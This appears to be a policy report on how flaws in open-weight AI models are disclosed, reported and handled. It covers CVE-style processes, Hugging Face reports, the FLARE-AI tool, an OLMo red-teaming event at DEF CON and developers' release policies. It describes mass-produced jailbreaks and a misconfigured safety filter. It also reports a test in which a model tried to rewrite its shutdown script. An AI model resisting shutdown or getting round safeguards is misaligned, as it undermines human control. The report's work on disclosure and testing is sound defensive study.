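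The finder also has some leverage, because they can publish the problem and argue the case in public if the maker refuses to acknowledge it. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that third-party disclosure has greatly sped up the release of patches.

A shared record-keeping system supports all this. Organisations authorised by the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme give each publicly known vulnerability a unique number. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the programme, handles disputes. Other schemes supply a severity score and a standard name for the type of weakness. Security scanners use the numbers and scores to automatically identify which of a company's programs need attention. When a vulnerability affects several makers, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can bring them together.

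Researchers have already applied the custom to AI. Google researchers found a way to make ChatGPT output some of its training data, told OpenAI privately, and waited the customary 90 days before publishing.

### Where software disclosure fits AI badly

A program either has a security hole or it doesn't, and one demonstration is usually enough to prove that it does. But models behave probabilistically, and their users expect some mistakes. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may lead only to an addition to the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter. But a developer may consider some failures unacceptable even once.

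Between these extremes, a report is a statistical claim, and either the reporter or the developer can get it wrong. A reporter might run a thousand prompts and submit only the ten worst answers, which would make a rare failure look common. A developer might dismiss a valid report by saying the model performs within its normal error rate, and outsiders could not check this if only the developer had the data.

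Open weights make it easier to reproduce a reported problem. Cattell and colleagues note that when a company runs a model on its own servers, users may not know which version they are using, and nobody outside the company can reproduce a problem after it has been fixed. With downloadable weights, the reporter, the developer and an independent referee can all run the same file. The report still needs to specify the settings and any filters, since these also affect the model's answers.

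A single flaw may also affect many models. Some jailbreaks work on systems from several developers, and a derivative can inherit a flaw from the model it was built from. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The person who found it therefore has to notify each developer separately.

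The hardest difference from software to accommodate is that a flaw in a model may have no patch. The developer may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine what it is for, and the flaw can still return in the next version. This weakens the reason for keeping a report secret. In software, secrecy gives the developer time to prepare a fix that will reach most users. With an open-weight model, the developer can use that time to alert hosts and companies that run the model so they can add filters, but it cannot repair the copies people already have. Publishing the details shows careful users what to avoid, but it also shows attackers what to exploit. There is no settled custom yet for how long someone who finds such a flaw should wait before publishing it.

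Cattell and colleagues propose an adapted process called coordinated flaw disclosure. The reporter submits prompts and the outputs the model should not have produced. The developer first checks whether these samples support the claim, then whether the behaviour contradicts the purpose and limits stated in the model card. A reporter whose submission fails either check can appeal to an independent panel. The panel may ask for the developer's data and examine them confidentially, so the developer could not win a dispute merely by citing figures that nobody else may see. After the developer accepts a report, software would periodically rerun the samples to check whether the fault has returned.

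### Discussion pages and report buttons

People usually download a model from a host, so the host's pages are the obvious place to complain. On Hugging Face, each model has a community tab where users can start discussions, and a menu item for reporting the whole repository (the page that holds the model's files). In 2024, Sidhpurwala and colleagues found no other reporting method that developers of public models shared. They objected that Hugging Face did not document the "report" function well enough for outsiders to inspect the process or the reasons behind reports. They added that many developers had obscure procedures of their own or none at all.

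Hugging Face's procedure for reporting a model has barely changed since March 2025. At that time, according to Hugging Face, a user who reported a repository chose a reason (ethical issue, legal issue, not working, or other) and wrote a description, and the site then opened a public discussion. Hugging Face's current *Moderation* page describes the same procedure. The company has changed how users report comments. They can now explain what is wrong, and the company promises that its moderation team will review the report. It makes no such promise in its instructions for reporting a model.

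Anyone can read the reports filed on Hugging Face. They are marked with a flag in the community tab, and researchers can collect them automatically, according to Hugging Face's *Reports on the Hub*. Other people who run the model can learn of a problem immediately, even if its developer never replies. But reports are published before they are triaged, and anything an attacker could use should be triaged first.

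In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) scanned 972,546 public applications that run AI models on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, and found thousands that leaked passwords or similar secrets. They reported the problems through developers' security channels where these existed and by email where they could find an address. Otherwise they used the discussion forum only to ask for contact details, and sent the findings privately once the developer answered. They sent 643 emails in all. They also told the platforms about 27 applications with backdoors, and the platforms had removed eight of them by the time of writing. These faults were in applications rather than models, but someone with a sensitive finding about a model's weights would have to choose between the same reporting routes.

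A safety report may also be hard to notice among other messages. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, classified 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face by topic, allowing more than one label per thread. They labelled 85 threads as requests for access, 36 as concerning bugs and errors, and four as concerning bias or content moderation. Some people who had asked for access complained of waiting days for an answer. The low count for bias and moderation suggests that developers and users treat these pages mainly as a help desk. It does not show that the models had few such problems, because users may have reported them elsewhere or not at all.

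A discussion page does not count as a feedback route by itself, but it does if the developer states in the model card that its staff read the page and will answer. It works better with a private address for findings that could help attackers. The report button would count as a route to the host if Hugging Face promised to review reports about models as it does reports about comments.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a fuller system. For vulnerabilities, they would keep most of the existing software process, including a confidential channel to the developer, a public policy on how the developer handles reports, and a CVE number. For hazards, a neutral committee would issue a number from a parallel series, an idea they take from Cattell and colleagues. A panel would settle disputes, and the developer would publish an advisory pointing to a public database entry.

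Sidhpurwala and colleagues also suggest a machine-readable notice, the Hazards Exposure eXchange (HEX), modelled on a format that software makers use to state whether a known vulnerability affects a product. The notice would list a model as affected, unaffected, fixed or under investigation, with a reason such as "guardrails in place" or "tuned out". This would suit derivatives well, because if someone found a hazard in a widely used parent model, the maker of a derivative could declare that further training had removed it, and users could look up the status without repeating the tests. But the notice would only be as reliable as the maker's own testing, and the researchers present HEX as an idea for further research.

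### FLARE-AI: one report, several recipients

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems, then built a tool to deal with the scattering of reports. Anthropic and Google each run one of the 12 systems and OpenAI runs two, and these four accept reports only about the company's own systems. The other eight belong to public agencies, security organisations and incident databases, and accept reports about any developer's models.

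The reporting systems differed in almost every respect. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a way to make reports public, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms ranged from seven fields on OpenAI's form at Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, to 53 on the form for MITRE's ATLAS database of attacks on AI. Few systems gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, although possessing the evidence may be a crime. Many AI researchers did not know that some of the reporting systems existed.

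Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, security researchers and incident databases. People who report flaws wanted a short form and warned that a long one would put reporters off. Those receiving the reports wanted more detail. Developers, for instance, needed the exact model version and whether the reporter had used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most existing forms had no specific fields for these details.

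FLARE-AI, the resulting open-source tool, has only six required fields but up to 30 in total, and users see only those relevant to their case. It works as follows:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and accepts nothing further.
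2. The other two answers sort the report into a type (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and determine which fields appear next.
3. The reporter names the affected model and describes the flaw, its effects and how to reproduce it.
4. The software produces a file that both people and computers can read. The reporter can download it and stop there.
5. If the reporter wants to send it, the software suggests recipients based on the contents, such as the model's developer, a security coordinator and an incident database. The reporter chooses among them, and the software delivers the report by email or directly into their systems.

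The tool does not store reports centrally by default, which limits what an attacker could steal. It can also convert reports into the formats that CERT and other bodies use.

FLARE-AI could make contact addresses easier to find, standardise how reports are received and send a report to several developers at once, but it cannot make them reply or change anything. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Their early evidence comes from sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found.

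Flaws in open-weight models can spread through fine-tuning, a problem Longpre and colleagues leave to future work. Automatic routing also needs a developer who can receive the report, and there may be no working address for an anonymous user who has merged two models and uploaded the result. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes an arrangement in which a coordination centre would label each report and organisations would subscribe to the labels that concern them. Meta, for example, could subscribe to "Llama 3.3". A company running a derivative of Llama 3.3 could presumably do the same, and would then hear of a flaw in the parent model even if neither the reporter nor Meta knew that the company existed. Whether anyone has a duty to pass reports on to such companies is a separate question.

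### The OLMo exercise at DEF CON

In August 2024 Ai2 let hackers test its open model OLMo at DEF CON, a hacking conference. The organisers used the event to try out the process Cattell and colleagues had proposed. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people took part over two days and submitted 200 flaw reports. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. An on-site panel from Ai2 and its partner, the UL Research Institutes, decided which reports justified a change to OLMo's documentation.

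Most participants typed prompts into a web page, then wrote a report arguing that the answers contradicted the model card. The panel judged whether the problem was significant, supported by the evidence and in conflict with the documentation. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not submit only the failures.

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review. Typically, a participant had found one prompt that produced a harmful answer. One such example would often prove a security hole in software, but here it showed only that a known kind of failure could occur. The panel therefore introduced two reward levels during the first day, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure.

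The smaller reward of $50 kept participants interested, but they also submitted a large number of jailbreaks because they could mass-produce them. By the end of the day, the panel had stopped paying for single-prompt jailbreaks and required evidence of a more general failure. One security engineer was frustrated first by the rejections and then by the new rule, but after several talks with the panel he learned to demonstrate systematic failures. His earnings of $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus, were nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without the early $50 payments. They recommend rewarding single examples within limits while designing the process around systematic flaws.

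The reports also exposed a mistake by the organisers. OLMo was running with WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful requests and answers. The panel had expected WildGuard to replace a harmful answer with a fixed refusal, but the organisers had set it up to send the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo did not always follow. This made jailbreaks easier, and many of the reports reflected the mistake directly or indirectly. Participants could not see how the two models were connected, so they could not have known which part had failed.

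Developers of open-weight models will often have this problem because other people decide which filters to run with the weights. If someone reports that "OLMo" gave a harmful answer, the fault may be in the weights, the filter or the way the two were connected. Only a fault in the weights is certain to affect everyone who downloads the model. To triage the report, the developer has to reconstruct a set-up it may never have seen.

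McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. Panel members had to work out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance, and consulted legal experts on other reports. They could also tell participants in person what was missing, which a developer with only an inbox cannot do. The organisers planned the event in three months and ran it on four separate pieces of software, so a permanent programme with better tools might need less labour per report, but it would also receive more varied reports than the hackers at the event submitted.

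### Reporting against a stated intent

The DEF CON organisers followed Cattell and colleagues in defining a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. To report a flaw, participants therefore had to point to a claim that the behaviour contradicted. Benchmark scores could not serve as such claims, because readers cannot learn from a score what the developer considers good enough or for which uses. The organisers wrote a new model card that combined benchmark results with statements of intent. They deliberately claimed too much, including that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, so that participants would have many claims to disprove.

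One participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the card could be read as endorsing the use of OLMo for legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. Ai2 had already ruled out this use in another document, but the participants had not received that document. The panel accepted the report and added an explicit exclusion of legal advice to the card.

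If the card had not mentioned any uses, OLMo's legal advice would have been just as unreliable, but the researcher would have had no claim to compare it with. The feedback route depended on the documentation. A developer that publishes more about a model gives people more grounds for reporting flaws in it, which creates an incentive to publish less. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's extensive card for Llama 2 with the card for a base model from the French company Mistral, which they consider too sparse for their process. Mistral's card was brief because the company meant others to train the model further and build it into larger systems, but a developer could also keep a card short to avoid complaints.

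A scope statement can have the same effect. Cattell et al. and Sidhpurwala et al. both give the sample entry "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." The entry is honest and useful to downloaders, but it would also let the developer close every report of prompt injection as invalid.

Cattell and colleagues try to limit this with a rule on common use. A purpose would come into scope once a set proportion of users or number of deployments had adopted the model for it, even if the developer had not intended that use. The rule would be hard to apply to an open-weight model, because its developer cannot count the copies in use. FLARE-AI's definition offers a simpler remedy. It includes violations of implicit policies, so a user could report a chatbot for encouraging self-harm even if its card did not mention the subject. Developers could not avoid reports by leaving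 a policy unstated, but recipients would have to use more judgement and disputes would be more common.

Another option, discussed by McGregor and colleagues, is for the developer to list the uses it supports and treat all others as excluded. This would give people who report problems a clear standard, but it would conflict with the usual practice of advertising models as suitable for almost anything and ruling out individual uses after they prove unsafe. McGregor and colleagues expect the best solution to combine the two approaches.

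### What a report can change after release

The quickest result a report can have is a change to the model card. Ai2 changed OLMo's card during the event to exclude legal advice, but the weights stayed the same, and the model could still invent court cases. McGregor and colleagues argue that the new wording makes responsible users substantially less likely to repeat the harm seen in two earlier incidents, in which lawyers submitted court papers citing cases that chatbots had made up. That seems optimistic, because a lawyer who uses an application built on OLMo will see the warning only if the application's maker has read the new card and passed it on.

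A report can also improve the next version of a model, though only people who adopt that version benefit. McGregor and colleagues expected later releases of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the jailbreaks found at DEF CON.

Hosted copies are easier to correct because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can add a filter, repair a faulty one or replace the weights for all its customers at once. The misconfigured WildGuard was a faulty filter, and correcting it required no change to OLMo. A host can also add a warning to the download page or take the model down, which affects future downloads.

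A feedback route does not alter copies of a model on other people's computers. When OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update in 2025, users did not have to do anything. If OpenAI had released the same update as open weights, it could have published the old version again and advised people to switch, but everyone running the model would have had to hear the advice and decide to follow it. But open weights also let other people test whether a reported fault is real, and anyone with the skill can train and publish a corrected version without waiting for the developer.

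How much a warning achieves depends on whether the model's users are the ones at risk. A law firm that learns that a model invents cases will want to check its citations, and a company that learns of a prompt injection will want to protect its files. Someone who downloaded a model to produce abusive images or plan an attack has no such reason to act on a report, and may learn from it how to misuse the model. Reports of flaws that enable this kind of misuse are most useful before the model is released. After release, they mainly help hosts, developers of later models and people defending against the misuse.

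## What developers of open models publish now

Almost all of the most popular open-weight models have model cards, and most of those cards mention safety. But very few of the hundreds of thousands of other models on Hugging Face come with any account of their risks. Several companies have also begun to publish their rules for deciding whether to release a model's weights. Those rules cover testing in more detail than disclosure or the handling of reports.

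### Model cards on Hugging Face

The largest survey, *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025), uses data from 15 June 2024, when Hugging Face hosted 700,072 repositories. It excludes gated repositories, whose contents are private, and those without a model ready for use. Of the remaining 456,545 projects, 15.9% documented some evaluation of the model, and only 2.2%, or about 10,000, documented its risks.

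Chakraborti and colleagues then examined whether developers who evaluate their models also tend to document risks. In 7,902 projects that gave enough information about the model and met the standards of both the Open Source Initiative and the Free Software Foundation, they found a strong positive association between the two practices, after allowing for factors such as a model's age, popularity and type of developer. Hugging Face's template may explain part of this association, since it encourages developers to look for biases and limitations during evaluation and to record what they find.

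Of these projects, 789 had entered the first Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models that Hugging Face ran from May 2023 to June 2024. Models with higher scores were less likely to come with documentation of risks, although one might expect skilled developers to be better at finding faults. Chakraborti and colleagues point to the incentives, since a leaderboard rewards average accuracy on fixed tests and a developer can climb it through small adjustments without looking for weaknesses. The correlation alone does not establish this explanation. People who submit many slightly different models might write short model cards for all of them, whatever the scores.

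Chakraborti and colleagues cite an internal study at Hugging Face in which people found the risks section the longest and hardest part of a model card to complete. Small volunteer teams may lack the expertise for thorough testing, and some developers may fear that a frank list of dangers will drive users away.

Chae and colleagues surveyed a much smaller and more prominent group, the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, 85.0% had an explicit licence, 75.2% had safety-related fields, and 21.2% had a use policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses. To see which subjects the cards covered, they searched them for keywords based on a list of AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Keywords for information security appeared in 288 cards, those for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in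 256, and those for harmful bias in 183.

More popular models did not have more thorough cards. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a card contained. The developer mattered more. Cards from the same company tended to resemble each other, and those from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Developers therefore seem to follow their own company's habits, and user demand has not led to fuller documentation for the most widely used models.

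A keyword search cannot distinguish a test result from a passing mention, and a long card will tend to contain more keywords than a short one even if it reports no more tests. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers. The 75.2% figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of these models that come with real risk information.

The 2.2% and 75.2% figures are compatible because they describe different populations. The 500 most downloaded models are equivalent to about 0.1% of the projects in the earlier survey. If 376 of them documented their risks and no other project did, the share across all 456,545 projects would be 0.08%. The surveys also took place 19 months apart and used different measures, and the earlier one excluded gated models. Hugging Face hosts vast numbers of amateur submissions alongside the work of large companies.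 Someone who downloads a well-known model will probably find a card that mentions safety, but most models on the site probably lack one.

For the same reason, the finding of no link between popularity and documentation applies only within the top 500. A model with millions of downloads may still be better documented than a hobbyist's experiment outside that group.

The share of models with a use policy depends heavily on whether Qwen's policy is counted. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would have raised the share from 21.2% to about 40%. Leaving them out was reasonable in a study of what reaches downstream users, because a person who reads only the download page would miss a policy on the company's website.

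### When developers say nothing

Surveys of model cards cover only what developers disclose, and a developer may test a model without telling anyone. In 2025, the *South China Morning Post* reported, according to the technology news outlet Digitimes, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its systems for frontier risks, the severe dangers associated with the most capable models. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the scope and timing of the evaluation were not available. Experts cited by Digitimes said Chinese companies kept such work confidential partly to avoid damaging market confidence. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, said that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, publish risk assessments regularly, partly to support their fundraising.

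Developers also sometimes disclose a safety measure without the details readers need to judge whether it is likely to have worked. Casper and colleagues tried to compare attempts to filter dangerous material out of training data. Some attempts worked well and others failed, but precise comparison was difficult because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed or how much computing power it used for filtering.

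Unpublished test results are no more useful to a downloader than no tests at all. But for someone judging the developer's conduct, an empty risk section is evidence of poor disclosure and only weak evidence of poor testing.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI, and the French developer Mistral, which came last. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. DeepSeek and Mistral both publish weights, but the grades cover six domains, including governance and technical research, and do not measure what individual model cards contain. To the extent that reviewers rely on public information, they will also give low marks to a company that tests its models but does not publish the results.

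### Which developers have a release policy

Many large developers have published frontier safety policies, which set out how they will handle severe risks from their most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere but no Chinese developers. The common elements include capability thresholds that trigger new precautions, security measures to stop outsiders from obtaining the weights, and safeguards on deployed models.

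Two of these elements fit open-weight models badly. Protecting weights from theft serves no purpose once the developer has posted them online, and many deployment safeguards work only on the developer's own servers. A policy for open weights therefore has to focus on the decision to release and on what the developer provides with the weights.

Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) presents the company's Frontier AI Framework as an outline of how it considers risk when deciding whether to release a model, in line with a commitment it made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. But a company can keep a promise to consider risk by testing a model, deciding that the danger is acceptable and publishing the weights, without telling downloaders what it found or where to report a problem. A release framework is therefore evidence that a company has a procedure, but users need that information to benefit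 from it.

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal policy on systemic risk. The policy covers models offered through DeepSeek's own website and programming interface (API), as well as downloadable weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), each channel needs a separate approval, so approval to offer a model online does not allow DeepSeek to publish its weights. The company remains committed to open weights and says the question is which channel and conditions suit each model.

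The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 is guidance for any developer whose open-weight models approach the frontier in areas relevant to risk. Tse and colleagues deliberately exempted the rest of the open ecosystem. Z.AI employees helped write the framework, and it uses one of Z.AI's releases as an example, but it does not commit Z.AI to anything for its next model.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, has taken a third approach by combining general principles with an account of one decision. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company assessed Inkling and Inkling-Small, two language models whose weights it had recently released.

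### What developers test

DeepSeek tests for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. In *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the fullest press account of the policy, 程 (2026) explains that evaluators answer three questions for each area: first what the model can do, then whether it tends to use that capability, and finally whether the safeguards available in the intended channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

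The answer to the last question depends on the channel, because the filters on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights. DeepSeek therefore leaves the filters out when it tests each candidate for open release.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia AI published the results on 25 November 2026. In one test, the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. ChinaTechNews reports that it did so at a rate of 40% without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. A company deciding whether to run the downloaded model needs the first figure, because its own copy may lack those guardrails.

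Testing without filters is only part of a worst-case evaluation. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes DeepSeek's test as one without "service-level safeguards", the same conditions an ordinary user would have when running the unaltered weights. To simulate a determined attacker, DeepSeek would also have to train away the model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

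Thinking Machines Lab included a study of that kind. It tested the Inkling models with its own evaluations, through four outside organisations, and by fine-tuning them to bring out their worst-case capabilities. The internal evaluations measured the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. They also covered direct requests for harmful content, misbehaviour when using tools, and harmful prompts paired with similar-looking harmless ones. These pairs spanned 17 languages and used text, images and audio.

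The outside testers had access to Inkling before its release, and each covered a different area:

| Tester | Area |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse, judged against the company's specification for the model's behaviour |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers |
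| Apollo Research | Loss of control, including scheming, sabotage and whether the model notices that it is in a test |

This split gave each subject to a specialist, but no two outside groups checked the same result. A second check would be most useful on weapons and hacking, where a missed capability could do the most damage.

Tse and colleagues want developers to test safeguards against more than fine-tuning. People can also alter a model by merging it with another, pruning parts of the network, editing its weights directly or steering its internal activity while it runs. A safeguard that survives one of these changes may fail under another. Because these tests require access to the model's weights and internal states, Tse and colleagues want auditors to have both.

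One proposal is to match the effort to the model's capability. Models more capable than the best closed ones would need the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. Models on par with the best closed ones would need standardised tests, and those well below would need only simplified tests. This would spare small developers most of the cost, if someone can tell in advance which models are well below the frontier. A general benchmark may not be enough to identify them, because a mediocre model can be unusually good at one dangerous task.

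Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if further evidence supports doing so. DeepSeek already includes it. The shutdown test favours DeepSeek's choice, since the behaviour was more than three times as frequent without filters, although a single test on one model is weak evidence about real use.

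Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argues that DeepSeek should have tested V3.2 even though the model was probably not capable enough to cause serious harm. Its reason is that only regular tests will show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and a developer has to know that before publishing the weights. This is a reply to developers who may regard all this as unnecessary for models that are plainly not dangerous.

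### How test results lead to a decision

DeepSeek compares each candidate model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models. It then assigns the candidate to one of three tiers in each risk area, regardless of its overall ranking.

| Tier | Level of the model in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation, including tests without service-level filters |
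| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines; risk mitigation; consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin; approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. For L2 models, the company prioritizes mitigations that still work after release, so it cannot rely on filters that a downloader can remove.

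Classifying a model separately in each area can reveal dangers that an average would hide. A model with mediocre results in mathematics and general knowledge could still match the best closed models at hacking. It would then be classified as L3 for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek could publish the weights only after finding an adequate safety margin in that area.

The boundary between L1 and L2 moves whenever another developer releases a stronger open model. A DeepSeek candidate slightly better at hacking than any open model is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a competitor publishes something better the following week, the same candidate becomes L1. This rule makes sense if the only concern is marginal risk, but it misses the build-up over many releases that Wallace and colleagues warned about. DeepSeek partly addresses this. 程 reports that for each identified harm it records the severity,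 the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the marginal and cumulative contribution of a release. DeepSeek's use of the cumulative figure will determine whether it can stop an L1 release.

Thinking Machines Lab faced the same problem with Inkling. Because neither model was among the most capable in the world, the company mainly considered whether releasing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models, and concluded that it probably would not. It acknowledged that not advancing dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient", so it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make existing capabilities easier to misuse.

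Tse and colleagues use a broader calculation that combines where people will deploy the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the result. A model that helps attackers find software flaws is less dangerous where defenders can fix those flaws quickly. Releasing a model may also improve defences, because hospitals and companies can run an open model on their own systems without sending data elsewhere. But outsiders will find it hard to check a threshold that depends on a whole society's resilience, and a developer who wants to release a model can easily be optimistic about that resilience.

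People who might misuse a model fall into four groups, from ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks to well-funded organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. A closed service can exclude some of these groups, but an open release reaches all four at once. Tse and colleagues conclude that a capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

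In August 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, a compromise between publishing weights and withholding them. Giving vetted partners access first lets them find problems while the company can still change or withdraw the model. Most public information about the process comes from Z.AI, including through the framework that its staff helped to write. That account omits the security partners' names and findings, so it shows that a staged release is feasible but not whether this one made GLM-5.3 safer.

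Thinking Machines Lab also favours widening access in stages, such as monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders, and would choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. It says that defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, but that each expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse the model. Moving slowly has a drawback too, because defenders gain little from studying a model that other models have already surpassed.

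In all these cases, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether to release it. To guard against bias, DeepSeek separates the teams that evaluate safety from those that manage releases, and its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. 刘 also doubts whether companies will keep to such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Nobody outside DeepSeek has a vote, so outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes.

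### What users learn about the result

DeepSeek's policy promises users more than a procedure. 程 reports that the company will publish a model card with every release of a general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. Together they will cover at least:

- the model's name, version, release date and provider;
- its architecture, size, context length and the types of input it handles;
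- the channels through which DeepSeek distributes it, and the licence;
- intended uses and known limitations;
- the training data and the treatment of any personal information in them;
- a statement that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, with the risk areas covered, a summary of the results, the main conclusions and the reasons for release.

The summary of results has to include any external evaluations. The final item is the most important because it connects the evidence to the decision. If DeepSeek published a model after finding that it matched the strongest open models at hacking, the company would have to explain why in the card. An earlier DeepSeek document introduced the basic principles and training methods of its models, with the stated aim of helping people use them effectively and avoid misuse. The new statement would concern a specific release rather than the company's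 models in general.

According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing the full safety-margin analysis for its most capable models. The decision on an L3 release depends entirely on that margin. Readers will see a summary and a conclusion but may be unable to check how far below the red line the model was, or how the experts measured this. If the details have to stay secret, a named outsider could confirm the verdict, as one could for OpenAI's undisclosed gpt-oss thresholds.

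DeepSeek's next few model cards will show how meaningful the commitment is, since a "summary of results" could mean a table of scores with the test conditions or just a sentence stating that the model passed.

Thinking Machines Lab published its account of Inkling after releasing the models. The company named the outside testers and the subjects each one tested, so readers can judge whether suitable specialists examined each risk and can ask those organisations about their work. Its summary of the internal evaluations is less helpful. The company writes that results in each category were in line with other open-weight models, but readers need the scores and the names of the comparison models to check this.

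Google and Alibaba differ in how much of their safety information they publish with the model. In the survey by Chae and colleagues, the cards for Google's Gemma models referred readers to a separate Prohibited Use Policy. Alibaba released Qwen mostly under the Apache 2.0 licence, and its cards did not mention its usage policy and contained little about safety. Alibaba has since released more open models, including one from its new Qwen4 series in December 2026, so the survey may not reflect its latest cards.

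A company can also treat models in the same family differently. Chae and colleagues found that DeepSeek applied its own licence, which lists forbidden uses, to some models. Its distilled models, which it made by training other companies' smaller models on its own model's output, came under the MIT licence and the terms of the base models. Documentation for DeepSeek, Mistral and gpt-oss models ranged from sparse to extensive. Reading a particular model's card is therefore more reliable than relying on its developer's reputation for openness.

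Ai2, the research institute behind OLMo, publishes training data and code as well as weights. But its model card for OLMo 2 gives only a brief warning that users can easily prompt the model to produce harmful content and that its statements are often inaccurate. Researchers can learn a lot about such a model by studying the data and repeating the training, but a small company that wants to know how the model behaves with vulnerable users needs a test result.

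### Where users can report problems

Meta gives the most detailed directions. In its use policy for Llama 3.3, it lists four places for reports:

| Problem | Where to report it |
|---|---|
| Faults in the model | A public issue page on GitHub |
| Risky content that the model produced | A feedback form |
| Bugs and security concerns | Meta's bug bounty page |
| Violations of the use policy or unlicensed use | An email address |

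The list covers more than technical attacks, so it is broader than many of the disclosure policies that Piao and colleagues examined. It includes misuse by other people, so someone who discovers a website using Llama for fraud can report it. But reporters must decide which category applies, and as Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge, they often cannot tell security problems from other faults. Meta asks people in the policy to report problems but does not promise to reply, so the four addresses are complete feedback routes only if its staff answer.

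DeepSeek's policy commits the company to accepting reports about released models through its published contact channels. Putting this commitment in a formal risk policy is an improvement on leaving it to custom. The policy does not mention a deadline for replies, a rule for deciding which reports are serious, or a commitment to publish what the company learns. Of the eight steps in a complete route, DeepSeek has committed to two, providing an address and accepting reports, and the rest depend on its staff.

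Feedback has a smaller role in the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI. Tse and colleagues require developers to monitor a model's effects through "available feedback channels" even for releases in the green zone, where the risk is broadly acceptable. The word "available" lets a developer use whatever channels it already has, so even a discussion page that nobody reads would arguably meet the requirement.

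Ai2's OLMo 2 card gives an email address for technical enquiries. Ai2's exercise at DEF CON showed that it could triage reports and change a card in response, but it had a panel and a budget for that event. The email address is a more modest provision, and a user might be unsure whether to use it to report that a model encourages self-harm.

Google runs a general reporting system for flaws in its AI products. For Gemma, such a system would also have to record the reporter's set-up, since staff might otherwise try to reproduce the problem on a hosted model that behaves differently.

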